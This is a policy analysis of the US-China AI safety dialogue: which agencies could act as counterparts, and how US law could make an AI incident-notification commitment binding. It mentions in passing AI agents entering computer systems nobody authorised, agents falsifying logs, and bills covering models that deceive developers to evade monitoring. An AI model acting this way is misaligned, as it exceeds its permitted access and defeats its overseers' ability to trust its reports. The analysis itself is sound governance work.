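Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. They agreed to set it up on Sunday 20 September, during about eight hours of talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to a top-level trade post, also attended. China's Commerce Ministry counts this session as the dialogue's first, according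 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent has a presidential mandate. He said in his New York speech in November that he was acting at Trump's direction, according to the Russian state news report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. In September, Beijing sent He, a lower-ranking member of the leadership with long experience of trade talks.

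Neither government seems to have publicly named a technical lead. The Board of Trade, which came out of the same summits, already has an agricultural working group. The Straits Times reported in November that the group would soon hold its first meeting.

### The American agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, has more experts in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI are voluntary, and it cannot license models or stop their release.

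CAISI's political position is weak too. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

The security agencies have more power but a narrower focus. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has AI expertise and far more influence than CAISI. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has tried to make his White House office the lead on frontier models, and it played a major part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on testing them. But that office mostly coordinates network defence and the response to ransomware.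 Neither body normally handles biological risks, such as a model helping someone design a virus.

The Energy Department has expertise that the others lack. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Asia Society describes the department as the only part of the US government that had made classified model evaluations an ongoing practice. It thinks these risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants third parties to gain the ability to build such weapons.

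The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the natural place for talks on military AI. It would be less suited to talks on testing commercial models, where the economic interests are large. Treasury leads the talks, though it has not traditionally handled AI and Bessent's own staff is small.

On 4 October 2026, after the Asia Society published its paper, Trump announced another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

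The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. Clayton said that the Force would review current law and consider what Congress might do. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a conventional regulator. One task that bears directly on the incident channel is to examine how people now report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relied partly on Reuters.

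The Force has the access to the president that CAISI lacks, but its leaders have little technical expertise. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives the backgrounds of the four leaders, who all studied law. Clayton also has an engineering degree, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was an executive at Uber, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, was a managing partner at a venture capital firm. They can hire testers or borrow them from CAISI. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, which would connect the Force to the China talks.

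By November other departments were organising themselves around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a statement that referred to Clayton as the Force's chair, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which makes the new body the department's main contact with the Force and directs it to counter misuse of AI by "foreign state and state-sponsored actors". Chinese officials will probably assume that this phrase includes them.

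A foreign official looking for the American lead could easily approach the wrong office. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office", according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement covered a name, a logo and a web domain, but gave the office no part in Clayton's Force or Bessent's dialogue.

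### The Chinese agencies and the Party bodies above them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public generative AI services, and it can keep a service off the Chinese market. This makes it the closest thing China has to a frontier-model regulator, though much of its work concerns what people may say online. Asia Society notes that Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

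Other ministries each cover part of AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has sometimes sent a vice minister to international AI safety meetings. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, directs investment in data centres and chips, and its influence over AI is growing. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The Foreign Ministry represents China on AI abroad.

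Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior Party figures who rank above the ministries. Cai Qi holds positions in the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the CAC, and in the Central National Security Commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang supervises science and economic planning, partly through the Central Science and Technology Commission. Zhang Guoqing, also a vice premier, oversees the industrial base. Vice Premier He Lifeng handles finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States, and has allies in the planning commission. An American negotiator who persuades He Lifeng has therefore not yet persuaded the officials above the CAC.

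China's military reports to the top leadership through its own channel, and civilian ministries cannot give it orders. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has a science and technology body that looks for commercial breakthroughs and connects them to military users.

Most Chinese expertise in model testing is in research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The scientist Zeng Yi, who sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Asia Society would treat his inclusion in the Chinese team as a sign of how Beijing approaches the dialogue. There is also an official document to work from, version 2.0 of an AI safety framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.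 China's cybersecurity standards committee and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) connects many of these institutes. They founded it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, with backing from the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan. It does not test models itself, though several members do. The Asia Society finds that CnAISDA is on good terms with Chinese AI companies, but that Chinese evaluators do not seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI's staff do. They also do not seem to have the links to police and security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions.

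The table sorts the main bodies by the Asia Society's five functions, with the Force and the present leaders of the talks added.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear risks; the NSA for cyber risks | Research institutes, including several in CnAISDA |
| National-security review | The NSA and other intelligence agencies; the National Cyber Director; the Pentagon | The two security ministries; the military; the CAC for online information |
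| Industrial policy | Commerce; the White House science office | The planning commission; the industry and science ministries |
| Diplomatic coordination | Treasury, which leads the talks; State | He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry, which lead the talks; the Foreign Ministry |
| Access to the top leaders | Bessent; Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force | Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng; the Party commissions |

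Both countries have at least one body in each row of the table, but the people in the first row have no reliable way to get a decision from the people in the last.

### Mismatches across the table

A counterpart here is a body in one government whose function and authority match those of the body it deals with in the other. CAISI and CnAISDA have similar names but differ in authority. CAISI is a government agency with a head who can speak for it, while CnAISDA is a network. If CAISI gave CnAISDA a test protocol and asked for Chinese results in return, CnAISDA would have to ask its members, and none of them would be obliged to agree. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to give a few of those members a clear testing role.

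CAISI is not an easy partner for China either. It evaluates Chinese models for the US government, and a report it published in September 2025 found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. A Chinese institute might reasonably wonder whether information it shares would appear in the next such report.

Putting finance and trade officials in charge helps because Bessent and He know each other, meet often, and can reach their presidents. An AI dialogue run by less powerful officials might never have started. But neither man can order a model test or change a military rule. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI to the press, but only the president and the Pentagon can turn it into orders for American forces. Trade negotiators also bargain over other things, and could be tempted to swap a promise on AI for a tariff cut. They seem to see that danger,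 since The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that they left export controls out of the New York talks on AI.

China's Foreign Ministry would pose the opposite problem. It is very skilled at negotiating wording on AI, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the CAC, the planning commission, the Ministry of Public Security or the military. It relies heavily on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. If it promised that Chinese developers would report a break-in within 72 hours, the CAC or another regulator would have to impose that duty, and the Foreign Ministry could only ask it to. The promise would be worth much more if an official from the regulator had approved it first.

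American rules complicate work with one of the better Chinese evaluators, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member. It is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. Commerce added it in March 2025, two months after Biden left office, although the Asia Society attributes the listing to his administration. The listing doesn't forbid conversation or the exchange of published research, but it could require an American laboratory to get a licence before sending the academy unpublished testing software. CAISI is part of Commerce, so the department would be inviting an organisation that it also restricts. Washington could choose another institute or license a narrow exchange in advance.

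### Geneva, May 2024

The choice of delegates explains only part of what happened at the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, published a detailed account of the talks soon afterwards.

The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Party's Foreign Affairs Office also sent representatives. The delegation included no one from the two security ministries or the military. The Foreign Ministry's arms-control department normally negotiates on global AI governance, but it did not lead this delegation. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, with AI safety as a secondary concern.

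Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. In Geopolitechs' reading, the United States wanted a professional exchange on AI risks.

Geopolitechs took the American complaint about AI misuse to be about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese complaint about technology restrictions was probably about export controls on chips. The Chinese also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The Americans did not say whether they agreed, and seemed reluctant to speak of global "rules" or "standards", preferring "consensus".

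The talks produced very little. Both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. They called the discussion constructive and said they wanted to continue. Geopolitechs described the talks as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but still considered that a success given the state of US-China relations. It expected a second round, which did not happen.

The sources disagree about who represented the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, and they blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Asia Society says that both sides relied on generalist diplomatic and security-council staff, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

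The disagreement is partly about what "technical" means. A diplomat might well call Chhabra and Center technical because they specialized in technology policy. But Chhabra had trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, and neither tested models professionally. This supports the Asia Society's description of the US leaders, though it doesn't show who else was in their delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander are right about the Chinese delegation's leaders, but that delegation also included officials from regulators such as the CAC.

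The Asia Society goes further and attributes the Geneva channel's failure to survive the change of US administration primarily to how the governments had staffed it, which is harder to accept. There was no second round during Biden's remaining eight months in office, so something had gone wrong before the transition. Model testers also could not have resolved the main complaints, which were about chip controls and Chinese surveillance. A CAISI scientist and a Shanghai evaluator might have usefully compared tests, but their governments would still have disagreed about chips. Better staffing would probably have saved part of the dialogue, but saving all of it would also have required an agreement to discuss chips and surveillance elsewhere.

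### One lead agency, or a political lead with working groups

Each government could put one agency in charge of AI safety, which would give the other side a clear contact and make it clear who was responsible for failures. But neither country has an agency that could take this on soon. The US candidates are too weak, like CAISI, or too focused on one kind of risk, like the National Cyber Director. China would have to put one body ahead of several powerful rivals, which Xi has so far avoided. The Asia Society compares the present to the early nuclear age, when governments built institutions after the technology had arrived.

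Alternatively, each side could have a senior political lead with small technical groups underneath. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and experts to attend together. Kimmel would begin with a working group on one or two subjects, and Xiao proposes a joint technical group that meets regularly. This arrangement is more realistic because Bessent and He already hold the top positions, so the governments would only have to add the groups. However, busy political leads may forget about a technical group once the summit is over.

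Different promises also need different people. The following pairs are one possible arrangement, which neither government has proposed.

| Commitment | American counterpart | Chinese counterpart | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging testing practices | CAISI, with Energy Department experts for nuclear risks | One named institute, with a CAC official present | The institute's authority to speak for the government |
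| Notifying incidents | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | CNCERT/CC, under the CAC | Permission to warn the other country without lengthy clearance |
| Testing before release | CAISI | The CAC, with its technical bodies | American power to require the test |
| Keeping humans in nuclear launch decisions | The Pentagon, with State's arms-control bureau | The Central Military Commission, with the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department | A place in a dialogue that trade officials lead |

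Incident notification is the one case where each side needs a single office, since a warning can't wait while two agencies argue about who should send it. Clayton's staff can call on every intelligence agency, but Beijing would hesitate to report an accident to the head of American intelligence, and Washington would hesitate to report one to the Ministry of State Security. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, and CNCERT/CC already handle computer break-ins, so an AI incident would be closer to their ordinary work. They would need AI specialists on call, from CAISI on the American side and from a designated institute on the Chinese side. Xiao would start more simply, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and let them develop into something more formal.

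A political lead needs a written mandate from the president or, in China, from a Party commission that stands above the agencies concerned. The mandate should name the agencies that must send people, say who settles disputes between them, and keep subjects such as chip controls in their own channel. Without a named person to settle disputes, any agency could block an agreement by failing to answer. He Lifeng's mandate would have to come from high enough to bind the CAC, and Bessent's would have to cover CAISI, which is in another department.

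The technical groups need a more detailed document. For a group on testing, it would cover at least four points:

1. What members may show without asking anyone. CAISI might be free to describe how it scores a test for biological risks, but not to hand over the questions.
2. Who clears everything else, and within how many days.
3. Whether members may contact each other between meetings. If every email needs a minister's approval, they will rarely write one.
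4. Where their conclusions go. A technical finding should reach the political lead in writing, and the lead should have to accept or reject it by a set date.

Outside experts also need a way to contribute. Kimmel suggests that Washington request public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did for the Board of Trade, which would be cheap and might bring in knowledge that no agency has. The laboratories could also lend specialists to a working group, but officials should still make the decisions, since a company has an interest in what counts as an incident.

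Negotiators can usually recognize a wrong counterpart within a meeting or two. The clearest sign is that the counterpart refers every question to someone who never attends. Some referral is normal, especially in China, where officials seldom improvise, and American officials also have to clear positions with other agencies, so it matters whether an answer comes back. If a delegation takes home a question about test methods in January and returns in March with a general statement on responsible AI, either the question never reached an expert or the expert wasn't allowed to answer it.

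Other signs point to more specific faults:

- Nobody in the delegation has ever run a model test, and technical questions get answers about principles.
- The experts agree on something and no regulator or agency at home changes its instructions.
- The discussion of AI risks keeps turning into one about tariffs or chips, which suggests that the delegates' real brief is trade.
- A contact point exists, but nobody answers. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the military telephone link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recalls. There the counterpart had plenty of authority and had apparently decided not to use the line.

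The two governments could look for these faults before an emergency by running a drill. One office would send the other an invented notice at an inconvenient hour, say about a Shanghai company's AI agent inside an American hospital's network. The receiving office would have 24 hours to find someone who understands the problem, reach the company and send an authorised reply. If the reply only acknowledges the notice, the office probably lacks either the experts or the permission to use them, and asking which was missing would show what to fix.

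## Giving a commitment legal force in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to tell the federal government when one of their agents breaks into someone else's computers. A president can sign an agreement to warn China about incidents, but needs domestic law to make OpenAI or Anthropic supply the information.

### Four kinds of promise

A president can put a promise to China into any of four forms.

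| Form | Who must consent | Whom it binds | How a later president can end it | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The United States, and companies only if courts can apply the text directly or Congress passes a further law | By giving notice under its terms, in practice without asking the Senate | The text before the vote |
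| Agreement approved by both houses | The president and a majority in each house | The United States, and companies if the approving law gives them duties | By giving notice to China, though only Congress can repeal the law | The text with the bill |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The United States, but rarely a private company | By giving notice under its terms | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report after signing |
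| Non-binding instrument | The official who signs it | Nobody, legally | By ceasing to follow it | The same monthly report, if the instrument is important enough |

A treaty is the hardest option to obtain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the incoming Senate, so if every senator voted, a united Democratic party would still need 11 Republicans to reach the required two-thirds. A treaty is also not necessarily permanent. President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected.

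When both houses of Congress approve an agreement, the approving law can also create duties for companies. Approval needs only simple majorities, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Nixon used this kind of agreement in 1972 for a five-year limit on missile launchers.

The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents were executive agreements, and neither went to the Senate. They are the obvious models for an AI incident channel, but private companies run most frontier models, and a duty on the government alone would not cover those companies. In 1971 such a duty covered everyone who could cause an accident with an American nuclear weapon, because the government controlled all of them.

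Obama used a non-binding instrument for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Trump left it in 2018 without needing anyone's consent.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also bars a president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with a law passed by Congress. The Act would not require either for a commitment to give notice of incidents, but it might for a binding version of the Shenzhen understanding, depending on whether a rule about human involvement counts as such a limit.

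The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 at first required presidents to report only binding agreements to Congress. In 2022 Congress extended the requirement to non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, and to any that a senior member of the foreign-affairs committees asks about in writing. The State Department must send Congress a monthly report with the texts and their legal basis, and later publish most of the texts. A signed memorandum on AI incidents would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether the two parallel passages of September do, and a committee chair could test this by asking for them.

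The amendments exclude non-binding instruments that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities. The memorandum that the two militaries promised in September could therefore be left out of the monthly report.

### Why the Medellín ruling matters for a laboratory

Texas police arrested José Medellín in 1993 for the murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He first complained after his conviction that nobody had told him about his right to consular help, and the Texas courts held that he was too late. In 2004 the International Court of Justice required a fresh review for 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín, regardless of state rules on late claims. In a 2005 memorandum, President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

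The Supreme Court first asked whether the international ruling was already law in Texas. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it needs no further act of Congress. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read these words as a promise that governments would act in the future. He pointed out that the Charter's remedy for non-compliance is a complaint, rather than a lawsuit, and that it goes to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

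The majority also rejected Bush's memorandum, holding that a president cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law on his own, because making law is Congress's job. Presidents have some power to settle private claims against foreign countries, but none had used it to make a state reopen criminal convictions. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the treaties already bound the Texas courts. Congress could have resolved the matter with a short statute but did not pass one in time.

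If a treaty with China read, "The United States shall ensure that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours," the duty would fall on the United States. If OpenAI reported nothing, China could accuse Washington of a breach, but an American court would probably find that OpenAI had broken no rule. The negotiators could instead write "every developer shall report" and declare the sentence self-executing. This would help, but on the usual view a treaty cannot create a crime by itself, and it is unclear whether it could impose a fine.

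Congress has required private companies to help the government meet a treaty commitment before. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress passed a law in 1998 that required American chemical companies to supply the information the government had promised to declare and set penalties for those that refused.

### The June order and the September Accord

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order that Bessent's team can show China as the American system for checking frontier models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other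 "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one.

Under section 3, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, and under section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still saw the order, together with a national security memorandum that Trump issued four days later, as a shift towards caution. The Asia Society notes a fear that even voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system.

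The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 9 September, a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If American researchers cannot read the procedure, China could hardly rely on it.

The order also does not require anyone to report incidents. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and the notification clause covers break-ins that nobody ordered.

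The White House Accord of 29 September is even less like a law, though its signatories matter more. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
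- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this.

Under these four promises, a company reports information about a break-in to its board but need not tell the government. The Accord also has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

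A public promise can also gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive their customers and has often done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. If a laboratory advertised outside audits and never commissioned any, the FTC might have a case. This wouldn't help with incident notices, because the companies haven't promised them.

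The Accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, Business Standard reported. A narrow definition would also limit what the American version of the incident channel covers.

### Compulsion under existing law

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets a president demand information from companies when this helps to administer the Act, and deliberate refusal is a crime. Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) used the Act to require developers to report the training of very large models, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024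 but never finalized it, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Trump could use the Act to require incident reports without contradicting his June order, which disclaims licensing and preclearance but not reporting. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an AI agent inside a power company's network would seem to fit, though an agent inside a Medicare statistics portal fits less well. If a company asks for confidentiality, the Act lets officials disclose its report only after the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. Under the illustrative clause, the US office would have 24 hours to get that determination before warning Beijing. The Act is also a poor basis for a lasting commitment because most of it expires unless Congress renews it every few years.

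Export-control law is faster and has heavier penalties. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, three days later the federal government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The Asia Society reports that officials used the Export Administration Regulations because they feared foreign adversaries and non-state groups could bypass the model's safeguards.

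Under these regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An order about foreigners could therefore lead to a complete withdrawal, because Anthropic probably couldn't check every user's nationality within days. The episode shows that the US government can force a laboratory to act in less than a week without new legislation.

The June order restricted access but did not create a duty to report. However, the Commerce Department can attach reporting requirements to export licences. It could therefore license a laboratory to serve foreign customers with a controlled model on the condition that the laboratory report any break-in by its agents within 72 hours. This would cover companies that need licences, but it might not cover a prototype that only American staff use. It would probably not cover models whose developers publish the weights,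 because the regulations generally exempt published technology. It would also bring export controls into the AI talks, where neither government has wanted them.

A third statute comes close to the notification clause. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA had postponed the final rule until 2026. The rule would require reports from the victims of a break-in, who may not know that the intruder was an AI system, and not from the developer whose agent broke in.

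### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to report "critical safety incidents" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day.

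The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, "loss of control" of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The bill's catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so neither of OpenAI's break-ins would count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Whether they would count as loss of control is unclear, because the bill does not define that phrase. OpenAI could argue that it had lost control of an agent for a few hours but never of the model. Adding a sentence to cover unauthorised entry by an agent that nobody had ordered to enter would settle the matter.

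The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and a company that ignored it could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would make this the only federal means of restricting a model on that ground, so an administration that wanted to repeat the June export order would have to cite a different danger.

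The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan is reworking the bill for the next Congress with broader incident reporting, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Among other lawmakers, Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is closer to the clause because it would require prompt reports of autonomous agents that escape control.

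Democrats will have majorities in both houses, but Trump can veto the bills they pass. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House, where Democrats hold about 259 seats, and 67 in the Senate. An incident-reporting law therefore needs either Trump's signature or votes from many Republicans.

### California, New York and the attempt to override them

While Congress debates, two states have passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to report incidents: California with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York with the RAISE Act.

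| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
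| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's deadline matches the 72 hours in the illustrative clause, though a company could delay the start of that period by being slow to decide whether an incident had occurred. California's definition would also miss many incidents. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare entry. The Hugging Face agents' falsification of logs might count as deceiving the developer, which requires no injury, but only if the deception also demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

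SB 53 permits California officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it, so a report may never leave the state. Before sharing one, officials must weigh trade secrets and national security. They cannot set up their own official channel to Beijing, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for other agreements with foreign powers. The federal government probably cannot order them to forward the reports. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not make state officers run a federal programme, although it left open whether Congress may require them to hand over information. California might well cooperate if asked. A written arrangement with CISA could ensure that it gets reports within hours of California receiving them, but the reports would still follow California's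 definition of an incident and its 15-day deadline.

The Trump administration and its allies have spent more effort on overriding state AI laws than on using them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate that a bill with 15-day incident reporting was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

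These measures put pressure on states but do not repeal any state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can displace state law without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. He is right that an executive order alone cannot do so. A federal agency can sometimes override state law through a valid regulation, but it needs authority from Congress. In July the FTC proposed only a policy statement, in which it argued that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with federal regulation. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over that law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled.

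An agreement with China might give a president a better argument against state AI rules. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with presidential agreements with Germany and other countries. A president could similarly argue that California's incident reports interfere with the federal channel to Beijing. The argument would probably fail unless he could identify a real conflict, since *Medellín* later treated such cases as a narrow line of precedent about settling legal claims.

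Congress could easily override state laws, but it is unclear what it would put in their place. A House draft from June included a three-year ban on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", while Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for a consistent national standard, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

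The worst outcome for the incident channel would be a ban on state reporting requirements without a federal one to replace them, because nobody would then have to report. A single federal requirement would serve the channel better than fifty state ones. Schruers's argument is strong here, because an office with 24 hours to warn Beijing needs to receive every report directly and in the same form.

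### What companies could argue in court

A developer could argue that a reporting law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. In 2024, after the company X sued, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies publish how they define hate speech and misinformation. Those reports were public and dealt with contested opinions, whereas the first notice in the illustrative clause would be confidential and contain dates, places and a telephone number. Drug makers have long had to report side effects to regulators, and courts have not treated that as censorship. The free-speech argument is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's published safety frameworks than against its incident reports.

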